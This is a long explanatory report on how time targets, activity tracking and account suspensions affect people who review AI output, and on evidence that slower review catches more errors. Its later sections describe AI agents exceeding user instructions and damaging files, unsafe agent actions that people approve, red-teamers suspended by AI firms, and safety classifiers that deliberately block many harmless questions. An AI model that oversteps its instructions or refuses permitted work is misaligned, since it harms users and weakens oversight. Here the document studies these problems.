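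Hubstaff knows that reading produces low activity scores. It discourages employers from setting activity quotas because they reward looking busy, and it advises comparing people with their own past scores and with colleagues who do similar work. Those comparisons would protect a reviewer who has always read slowly, but not one who becomes more careful, because her activity would fall below her own baseline. Hubstaff also recommends looking more closely at scores that stay under 20%, and a reviewer who mostly reads could easily score below that every day.

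### What raters of AI output report

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Among respondents, 69% had to meet time targets called AETs, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them to someone else at least occasionally because the target was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping protects a rater's own metrics, but the tasks that need the most reading may then go to raters who are willing to rush them.

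One contractor on Google projects described fact-checking all day with five minutes for each task. Andrew Lauzon, a union member who rates AI output at GlobalLogic, a Google supplier, said in an interview that raters who did not know something were supposed to ask Google's Gemini model and move on, because an hour of independent research took too long. A rater who follows that instruction may be using Gemini to check its own output, and other clients pay for software to catch annotators who do much the same thing.

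Fixed targets are probably hardest on disabled raters. About a third of respondents reported a disability, but only three of 42 said they had any accommodation at work.

An employer had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Outlier told one former worker that it had suspended the account for violating community guidelines, and support staff answered a query with what looked like a template. Three months later a manager got the account reinstated. The worker never learned of a specific violation and blamed automated flagging, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The survey doesn't show how many suspensions resulted from slow work. Many respondents may not have known why they were suspended, since 86% found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear.

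These percentages describe only the people who answered, not all data workers. AWU-CWA, a union that is recruiting these workers, and TechEquity tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. These methods probably reached people with grievances more easily than contented ones. The respondents themselves judged the targets too short, and nobody checked their ratings for errors, so the survey can't show whether extra time improves accuracy.

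The Guardian heard similar accounts when it interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for a September 2025 article, which Casilli (2025) reposted in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater's timer started at 30 minutes per task and shrank to 15 about six months later. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. If a task contains two such responses, as another rater described, reading them once at 240 words a minute takes about four minutes. That leaves about 11 minutes for checking facts and rating, while a five-minute target would leave less than one.

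Another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said managers first told her not to worry about time. Days later they told her the opposite, and soon asked why she had spent an hour on one task. After two months a supervisor asked her to "just get the numbers done". Her work included entering details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, though she had no expertise in the subject.

GlobalLogic declined to comment to the Guardian. Google said that its suppliers employ the raters, and that their ratings are among many aggregated data points and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Aggregation reduces the effect of one hasty rating, but averaging removes only random errors. If a fault takes ten minutes to find, raters who are given five minutes will all miss it.

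Sometimes the client may want only a quick impression. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes guidelines for rating Bard, Gemini's predecessor, under which raters in some cases did not need "to perform a rigorous fact check". In those cases, a rater who performed one was doing more than Google had asked, and a short timer was at least consistent with the instructions. But in its training documents, Google also asked contractors to judge Bard's dosage advice for a blood pressure drug, where a quick impression could miss a dangerous error.

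*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic's content moderators must also meet a 97% accuracy requirement, and that managers forbid them to ask each other too many questions. Where a strict timer applies as well, a careful moderator has to risk missing either the time limit or the accuracy requirement. Google told Fraizer that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, is responsible for the workers' conditions.

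### Trackers on tutors and freelancers

In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI told the employees who tutor its chatbot Grok to install the monitoring software Hubstaff, even if they had to use their own computers. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company’s Employees Under Surveillance* summarizes Business Insider's report on the order. xAI said in an email that the software would give "clearer insights into daily tutoring activities". It promised to monitor only websites and applications during working hours, though tutors also had to allow screenshots. After Business Insider asked for comment, xAI let tutors wait to install Hubstaff until they received a company laptop.

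Hubstaff can also record keyboard and mouse activity, but no public evidence shows that xAI set an activity quota. The use xAI described is less risky for a slow reader, since a list of open websites would show her checking sources. Josh Dzieza reported for The Verge and New York Magazine that Mercor, which hires people to train AI models, uses a similar monitoring program called Insightful to manage more than 30,000 workers.

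Brad Salomons, a retired government employee, began doing AI training work in late 2025 for a platform he does not name. In his blog series *digital boss* (Salomons, 2026), he describes software that treated mouse movement as work. If his score fell below a quota of 65%, he risked going onto a list of people with restricted access to tasks. By Hubstaff's formula, a score of 65% requires 390 active seconds in every ten minutes, which leaves three and a half minutes for reading without moving the mouse. Hubstaff considers 40–60% normal for a full working day, so many people in ordinary office jobs would miss this quota, though the platform's software may calculate its score differently.

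Salomons began moving his mouse around the desk as he read. Later he stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching video, because they would lower his score however well he did them. In a later post, Salomons recounts that the platform also timed his tasks and gave them to someone else if he ran over, and that he found himself rushing. His account covers one worker on one platform, so it can't show how common such quotas are, but he did learn from his score to avoid the tasks that needed the most attention. Moving the mouse while reading could also get him flagged by a bot check, because a pointer that moves without any clicks may resemble a script that simulates activity.

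Outlier allegedly collects much more. The European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's data protection law on 27 October 2026 and announced them in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). According to a Reuters report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's freelancers as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Scale rejected the allegations the next day and said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. No regulator had found wrongdoing when Popular AI reviewed the case on 3 November in *The people training AI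 say they're being surveilled* (2026).

Such a recording could help or harm a careful annotator, depending on how the platform uses it. A person watching the replay would see her open a source, return to a passage and change her rating, but a score calculated from the same recording might reflect only how rarely she moved.

American law mostly addresses whether workers know about monitoring. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists Delaware, New York, Connecticut and Maine among the states that require employers to notify workers of it. Notice lets a reviewer learn that she has an activity score, but it doesn't make the score fairer. A few workers have negotiated stronger protection. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that in 2024 contractors who handle Google's help pages for Accenture won a union contract that prohibits keystroke and mouse monitoring.

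### Idle time in other skilled jobs

Professionals outside AI were making the same complaints several years earlier. Jessica Hornig, a Rhode Island social worker, supervised two dozen social workers and therapists at the insurer UnitedHealthcare. In *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score*, a New York Times investigation by Kantor and Sundaram (2022), she said their laptops marked them as idle while they counselled patients or visited drug treatment facilities. Performance evaluations rated the social workers from 1 to 5 on how long they had been digitally engaged, and the ratings affected their pay. Hornig's team spent hours each week compiling other records of their work. A spokesman for Optum, another part of UnitedHealth Group, said that the company considers several factors and that no single measure can fully assess performance.

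Carol Kraemer, a finance executive, earned $200 an hour at ESW Capital, a group of software companies. Her employer's tracker divided the day into ten-minute units and photographed her face and screen at an unpredictable moment in each. If she was pausing at that moment, she could lose ten minutes' pay. Time spent reading printouts and working out sums on paper counted only if a manager approved it afterwards. Kraemer said she had to spend 55 or 60 hours at the computer to be paid for 40, which works out at between $133 and $145 an hour. ESW did not respond to the reporters. Kraemer later sued the firm that managed ESW's workers, and the case was settled.

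More frequent photographs would not have solved her problem, because visible activity was the wrong thing to estimate for someone paid partly to think. Random sampling gives a fair estimate of how much of the day someone spends visibly active, and more samples only make that estimate more precise.

The comparison with AI reviewers is imperfect because Hornig's colleagues were away from their laptops or talking to patients, whereas an annotator usually reads on the monitored screen. A tracker could in principle detect that she has a long answer open and is scrolling through it, but the activity percentage leaves that information out.

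### Why checking disappears when only output counts

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled what happens when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. Applied to a reviewer, let q be the effort she puts into finishing ratings, which the contractor counts, and c the effort she puts into checking them, which nobody sees. She receives a fixed wage w plus a reward a for each unit of q, and her work has a personal cost C that depends only on her total effort. She chooses q and c to make

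w + a × q − C(q + c)

as large as possible. If she moves one unit of effort from checking to finishing, her total effort and its cost stay the same, but her pay rises by a. However small the reward is, she therefore does best by not checking at all. If a is zero, moving effort gains her nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a reward for results, so she may as well divide her effort the way the client wants. They conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of output and the worker responds strongly to incentives.

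At the flat fee of $1.25 per task from the earlier example, a reviewer who spends four minutes on each task earns $18.75 an hour, and one who spends ten minutes earns $7.50. A fixed hourly wage would remove this $11.25 penalty for being thorough, but reviewers would still have an incentive to rush if the contractor dismissed them for low output.

The result is less extreme in real jobs because many raters care about getting the answer right. Gold questions also partly reward checking, though only for faults already in the answer key.

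Hospice chaplains in Minnesota described something close to what the model predicts. In 2020, their employer, Allina Health, began requiring more "productivity points". Visiting a dying patient could earn as little as one point, and phoning grieving relatives a quarter of a point. One chaplain told Kantor and Sundaram about "spiritual care drive-bys", in which looking in on a sleeping patient and speaking to the nurse counted as a visit. Allina called the change a success and said patient satisfaction had risen. Its scores may be accurate on average without reflecting what happened to the patients who were asleep.

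The theory does not favour reviewers on every point. It predicts that people who work from home, as annotators often do, should have more of their pay tied to performance. It also implies that employers should restrict outside activities most strictly when the work is hard to measure. That reasoning supports a tracker that checks whether a rater is doing another job during paid hours, but not a score based on mouse movement, which rewards something the client has no use for.

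### Why employers time the work

Employers who pay for unlimited hours risk paying for work that nobody did. Despite his complaints, Salomons did not object to time tracking itself, because he thought people would abuse self-reported hours. Former supervisors told Kantor and Sundaram that the tracker at Kraemer's company exposed people who played video games, used bots to imitate typing or passed their work to someone cheaper. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a 404 Media report that people training OpenAI's models had also cheated, by using AI.

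Clients have a financial reason to set time targets even when everyone is honest. At $15 an hour, 10,000 ratings cost $12,500 in wages if each takes five minutes and $25,000 if each takes ten. A target lets the client predict that bill and compare bids from different contractors. It also gives contractors a reason to promise short times. A worker at Digitive, a subcontractor, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the man in charge of rating projects for Google had warned staff to reduce their times or lose their jobs, because they had not yet secured the project. A contractor that wanted to allow ten minutes would have to persuade the client that its ratings were worth twice as much as five-minute ratings, which is difficult if the client has no good measure of quality.

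Timing data is most convincing when it shows that a review was impossibly fast. Doctors at the American insurer Cigna used a program that let them deny certain claims in bulk, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, according to reporting by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum that PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, reposted. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Cigna said it created the system to speed up approval of claims for routine screenings, and it later published a rebuttal. But its dashboards in early 2022 included a figure, much like a productivity score, that reflected how fast each doctor cleared cases. Cigna was therefore treating speed as a sign of productivity when the same kind of data could have shown that doctors were not reading the files.

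A long review time is much weaker evidence than a short one, because the person may have been reading closely, struggling with the instructions or taking a break. A minimum time can catch some rubber-stamping, although anyone who knows about it can leave the page open and wait. A maximum time penalizes thorough reviews as much as padded ones.

Reviewers can also face time pressure without a timer. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* draws on an industry panel they held in New Zealand about people who check AI-generated documents. An employee with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but the expert correcting it needs hours, and reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up. If three colleagues each send the expert one report a day and each report takes four hours to check, she has 12 hours of work in an eight-hour day.

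## Does slower review catch more errors?

Extra review time usually improves accuracy, so timers and activity scores that discourage it can harm oversight. In most of the studies that changed how long people had, they checked less well when they had less time, although extra minutes help less and less, and on some tasks not at all. The clearest evidence comes from patent examiners and radiologists, so it applies to oversight reviewers by analogy. Newer studies cover oversight work directly, such as checking AI-written code or approving an agent's actions, but few of them controlled how long people had.

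### Care, difficulty and distraction

A long review time may reflect close reading, a hard case or an interruption. Close reading should reduce errors, while hard cases and interruptions tend to go with more of them, so a simple comparison of review times and errors mixes opposing effects.

Suppose a radiologist spends 5 minutes on each easy scan and misses something in 2% of them, and spends 20 minutes on each hard scan and misses something in 20%. Her error rate is ten times as high on the scans she reads slowly. If her employer concluded that slow reading causes errors and halved her time on the hard scans, she might miss something in 30% of them.

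Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* describes a study in which scans with diagnostic errors had taken longer to interpret. Hard scans could have caused both the errors and the delay, though Yee presents the errors as the cause of the delay. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a smaller comparison, in which CT scans with errors had taken 25.8 minutes on average and control scans 25.0. The comparison used 27 scans and times varied widely, so it could easily have missed a difference of several minutes in either direction.

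Distraction is a particular problem online. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on labelling tutoring data, a few participants disconnected, did something else and came back later, which produced some extreme completion times. Searles and colleagues discarded their slowest CAPTCHA times because they suspected the same cause. A client who sees a forty-minute completion time can't tell how much of that time was spent working, but these cases don't show that slow crowdworkers are generally inattentive.

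### Studies that changed the time

Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) measured how fast five radiologists normally read abdominal CT scans, then randomly assigned each of them 12 scans to read at that speed and 12 to read twice as fast. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans (10%) to 16 in 60 (about 27%). Harder scans are unlikely to explain the increase, because the researchers set the pace and the two sets were similarly complex.

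Four of the five radiologists did worse at the faster speed, but that is a small sample, and radiologists who have to double their pace for an experiment may do worse than those used to reading fast. In an interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with cases closer to a normal workload. According to *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* in Radiology Business, small samples are common in this field.

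A much larger natural experiment comes from the US Patent Office, which gives examiners a set number of hours per application and cuts that time by 10–15% at each promotion. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at the lowest grade studied and 23.4 at the highest. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners as they were promoted. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners shouldn't have received easier ones.

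The same examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at the highest grade than at the lowest, or about 10 points higher after separately adjusting for years of experience. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down while the examiner stayed at the new grade. If examiners simply became more lenient with age, the rate should have kept rising between promotions.

Time pressure pushed decisions towards approval because an examiner must find and write down a reason to reject an application but needs almost no justification to grant one. The share of rejections for obviousness, which often require piecing together several earlier documents, fell as examiners had fewer hours. Many reviewers face a similar imbalance. A rater may have to explain any fault she reports but can select "no problems found" with one click.

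The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Inventions approved by examiners at the highest grade were 7 percentage points less likely to be patented in both places than those approved by examiners at the lowest grade. This is an imperfect test of whether a patent is valid.

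The top two promotions also reduce supervision, which could explain part of the rise in grant rates after them. But grant rates also rose after the earlier promotions, which do not formally change supervision. Even the first cut in review time, from 45.1 hours to 39.5 in artificial intelligence, came with a rise of about 4 points, so these examiners had apparently not reached the point where more time stops helping.

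Time limits can also make mistakes worse without making them more common. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and later with an AI's estimate. Each time, they had a time limit on half the images. Wrong AI advice overturned correct first judgements at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not raise that rate, but it made participants rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger.

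*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with less consistent results. In one, people with more time were more likely to move far enough away from wrong AI predictions. In another, where people saw the AI's advice after making an initial decision, more time made them more likely to accept it, which helps only when the advice is right.

### Where extra minutes stop helping

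Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from search theory to describe checking. If a draft contains a fault that takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

When κ is 5, a reviewer finds 63% of faults in five minutes, 86% in ten, 95% in fifteen and 98% in twenty. The second five minutes add 23 percentage points, and the fourth five minutes add only 3. On these numbers, a rater whose timer stops at five minutes would miss more than a third of the faults.

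How long she should check depends on how common faults are and how much damage they do. Let q be the share of drafts with a fault, R the minutes needed to repair one, and c the minutes it costs somebody later if she misses it. The checking time that minimizes the total is

V* = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

and she should not check at all if q is below q†. Lijo's example has a repair time of 10 minutes and a later cost of 600, so q† is 0.85%. If one draft in ten has a fault, she should check each draft for about 12 minutes. If one in a hundred does, she should spend less than a minute. A single time target for both kinds of draft would be wrong for at least one of them.

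Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, so applying it to people is an assumption. The model also assumes that anyone who looks long enough will find the fault. A rater with no medical training could read an answer about chemotherapy for an hour without noticing a wrong dose. One way to allow for this is to multiply the formula by the share of faults she can recognise. If that share is 40%, doubling her time from ten minutes to twenty raises her catch rate only from 35% to 39%. Training that raised the share to 60% would let her catch 52% in the original ten minutes.

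### Checking AI-written code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 programmers completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automated checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others.

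The difference overstates the value of slow reading, because someone who finds a defect then has to spend time repairing it. But participants also spent 62% of their time not typing when they succeeded and 43% when they failed. Reading and thinking would explain this, and a tracker that counted only keystrokes would have rated the successful reviews as less active.

Success also varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking that the balance was zero. Rerunning the supplied example, even many times, would not necessarily reveal it. In 23 of the 71 cases, participants made only generic checks like this. In five others, their output exposed the defect but they did not realise what it meant.

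Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-half results. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of those checks led them to recognise the defect. However, reviewers may not notice when they need to look longer. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Elapsed time on real projects is harder to interpret. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that AI-written changes to security code on GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code, had a median review time of 3.92 hours, compared with 0.11 hours for other AI-written changes. The security changes also drew more than twice as many comments, so reviewers probably examined them more closely. But the review times include waiting, and security code may be harder to review. How reviewers spend their time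 may matter as much as how long they take. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 reviewers, respondents ranked running the code higher among the activities that take up their review time when an AI had written the code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that less scrutiny may do little harm. It analyses the work of 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled, and the share of changes that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Yet the share that developers later had to undo declined slightly. That share should have risen if hasty approval had let through many more serious defects.

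Another possible explanation is that automated AI review, which grew from about 19% of changes to 84% in the same period, caught what people missed. People also don't undo a change if nobody has noticed its faults. He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. In an opinion piece, Monperrus goes further and argues that people should not check AI output at all, because they can't keep pace with it and end up approving everything. This argument is about volume and doesn't show that a person with enough time adds nothing.

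### Approving an agent's actions

Before an AI agent sends a file or deletes a message, it may ask someone to approve the action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 12 such decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Median time | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved |
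|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 55% | 92% |
| The exact details as well | 23.4 seconds | 43% | 90% |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 38.6 seconds | 33% | 88% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 33.2 seconds | 24% | 86% |

In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent asks to send a file it has filled with raw invoices. A reviewer who sees only the file name and the recipient can't detect the problem, however long they think. The reviewers who saw the log took longer because they had evidence to read, and they approved fewer unsafe actions.

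People decided about five seconds faster with the last screen than with the log, and they approved fewer unsafe actions. After adjustment, though, the difference could be anywhere from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either screen.

Uninformative prompts also contribute to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine when the prompt doesn't show the code in the script. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts, so nobody spent any time on the decision.

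Fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people supervising an agent that sometimes exceeded its instructions. Compared with asking about every action, letting people write standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under those rules.

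People who watch an agent live have to keep up with its speed. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Being able to pause the agent would have helped them more than having plenty of time to review afterwards.

### Slower without being more accurate

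People can also spend longer on a decision without judging better. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented disease from images, with advice from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Johnson told a randomly chosen group that the disease was life-threatening and that they would lose part of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. Johnson told the others that the disease was mild, and gave them a smaller bonus and an easier target. With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each decision but was no more accurate and followed wrong advice more often.

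When the stakes were low, people who took longer were more likely to keep their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. Johnson reports that under high stakes, people who took longer were more likely to defer to wrong advice. But the published estimates suggest that time had no link to resisting wrong advice under high stakes, because the two effects almost exactly cancel. Johnson varied the stakes and not the time, so the experiment can't show what a deadline would have done. It does show that a client can raise the pressure and get slower work that is no more accurate.

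Good tools can make review both faster and more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked court cases with an AI assistant that cited its sources were more accurate and 24–34% faster than people without it. A reviewer who spends less time searching for the relevant passage can finish sooner without reading it less carefully.

### When time is a fair sign of care

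An impossibly short review is good evidence of carelessness. Otherwise, time is a fair sign of care only when the cases are similarly difficult, the reviewer has the evidence she needs and the skill to use it, and she was working throughout. Time is also more useful for comparing one person's reviews with each other than for comparing different reviewers. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they spent longer than they usually did, but participants who were slower overall did not give themselves higher ratings.

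Review time is an unreliable sign of care when cases differ in difficulty, when the error isn't visible on screen, or when the reviewer could have been away from her desk. In those situations, a long review neither proves diligence nor justifies a penalty. But a client who shortens everyone's review time should expect to lose some accuracy, unless the reviewers also get better evidence or tools.

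## What happens when an auditor's job looks like abuse?

Some auditors do what abuse detection systems are built to stop. A red-teamer asks a chatbot for harmful output. A researcher testing for discrimination may open several accounts under different names and collect thousands of answers. An internal auditor reads files that belong to other teams. AI companies have suspended researchers for such work, and since June 2026 the safeguards on one leading model have blocked or diverted many of the questions independent evaluators asked it. Most of this evidence concerns oversight work directly, but it comes from individual cases and small tests, so it doesn't show what share of auditors are affected.

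### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

A bot check is wrong when it classifies a careful reader as a script, but a misuse detector that flags a red-teamer may be right about what the red-teamer did. Suppose 100 accounts ask a model for something its rules forbid, and 30 belong to researchers and 70 to people who want to use the answer. The detector flags all 100, so its precision at detecting forbidden requests is 100%. If the company then suspends all 100 accounts for abuse, 30 of the suspensions are wrong.

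A better detector might not help. By Bayes' rule,

odds of abuse after seeing the behaviour = odds before × P(behaviour | abuser) / P(behaviour | researcher)

If researchers and abusers send the same requests, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay at 70 to 30, however sophisticated the software is. In practice the two groups differ a little, since a researcher may try many variants of a question while an abuser wants one usable answer. But red-teamers imitate abusers on purpose, so skilled ones are harder to distinguish from abusers by their behaviour.

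The facts that would distinguish the auditor from an abuser, such as who she is and who authorised the test, lie outside the session. Anthropic draws the same conclusion about hacking in a post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. It puts red-teaming and bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) in the same category as break-ins, because only context separates legitimate uses from harmful ones. Anthropic expects to block both until it can limit access to people it trusts.

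### Researchers who lost their accounts

The main documented case comes from people who do this work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended researchers during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most details to protect the people involved and gives no count, so outsiders can't calculate a rate or tell which suspensions began with an automated flag.

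"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes one case involving the artist Reid Southen, one of its 23 authors, who had helped show that Midjourney could produce images that plagiarise existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the research, without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open a new account. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten users with suspension or legal action over this kind of research, so its detectors may have been working as the company wanted.

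Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but a researcher who needs the same account for other projects has a lot to lose from one suspension. They report that fellow researchers waited to see what others got away with, or chose milder topics than the ones that worried them most. These observations come from informal conversations among people who had decided to do the research anyway, so they leave out anyone the rules deterred completely, though they may also over-represent people with a grievance.

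The paper also compared the policies of seven companies. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and the paper found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. The legal protection that some companies promised outside testers mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. A researcher checking whether a model would produce hate speech usually had no such promise. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a tester had acted in good faith.

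Companies sometimes block researchers they have correctly identified. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the people behind New York University's Ad Observatory, whose volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw. Facebook, which had ordered the project to stop the previous autumn, cited its ban on automated data collection and its privacy obligations to the US Federal Trade Commission. A commission official replied that those obligations did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook was deliberately enforcing its terms of service, so a more accurate detector would not have kept the accounts open.

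### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary promises. One, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue researchers who test the company's models in good faith. Without it, American companies could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under the section of copyright law that covers getting around technical protections. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep them confidential for up to 90 days, and avoid harming users or exposing their data. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Its promise would not protect anyone from criminal charges, which matters for researchers testing whether a model produces illegal images.

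A technical safe harbor would protect the researcher's account. In one version, a university or another trusted body approves researchers in advance, gives them access through its own keys, and takes responsibility for any misuse. In the other, the company can still suspend an account, but it must offer a transparent appeal and reinstate anyone who was doing good-faith research. Advance approval establishes the researcher's purpose before the detector acts. An auditor who has to establish it on appeal may meanwhile be locked out of a product that the public is still using.

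OpenAI extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft. According to a summary that some of the draft's authors wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, another developer, Cohere, allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise. Progress then seems to have been slow. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

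In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which connects organisations with outside security testers, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that any company can adopt. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI, for example, chooses the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, which takes some of them five to ten hours a year.

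Both companies have since invited more reports from the public. OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty in March for safety and abuse problems that don't count as security flaws, and Anthropic opened a programme for reporting ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Neither programme lets an outside body approve researchers, which is the part of the proposal that would help someone whose findings embarrass the company.

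### Safeguards that block or downgrade requests

A blocked request does less damage than a suspended account, but an evaluator can run into many in a day. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI development. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators who connected their own software to the model got a refusal unless they had set up the same fallback.

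Anthropic made the classifiers overcautious on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company considers probably harmless but blocks anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin was much larger than for any earlier model. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew it would block some benign requests at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a beginner's question about protein triggered a downgrade the day after the launch.

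Published rates vary widely. Tech Jacks Solutions relays Anthropic's early average for all sessions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects results from independent evaluators, including Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is a small, unsigned test that uses multiple-choice exam questions.

| Source of the figure | What it covers | Blocked or diverted |
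|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Ten general tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long practical tasks | About 35% |
| seconds0 | 120 exam questions | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Much of the variation comes from what people asked. In the seconds0 test, Fable 5's classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. They also blocked 11 of 15 on virology, where the tester expected flags. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but if the questions were typical, the true block rate for high-school biology was very probably above 78%.

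Only the seconds0 figure is close to a false-positive rate, because all its questions were harmless coursework. The other rows count every block, including any that Anthropic would consider correct. The cybersecurity results also conflict, since seconds0 recorded no blocks on 15 computer security questions. Those questions tested textbook knowledge, and the classifiers may react mainly to practical tasks.

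For an evaluator, a blocked question also distorts the measurement. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered the refused questions, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Those scores ranked it 2nd and 94th. Neither measures what Fable 5 can do on its own. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who overlooked the log would credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

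Anthropic originally planned to degrade its answers to some AI-development requests without telling the user. This would have been worse for evaluators than a visible refusal, which they can count and report, because secretly weakened answers would have made their results wrong without their knowing. Critics objected that the plan would hinder academic benchmarking, and within about a day Anthropic switched to visible downgrades.

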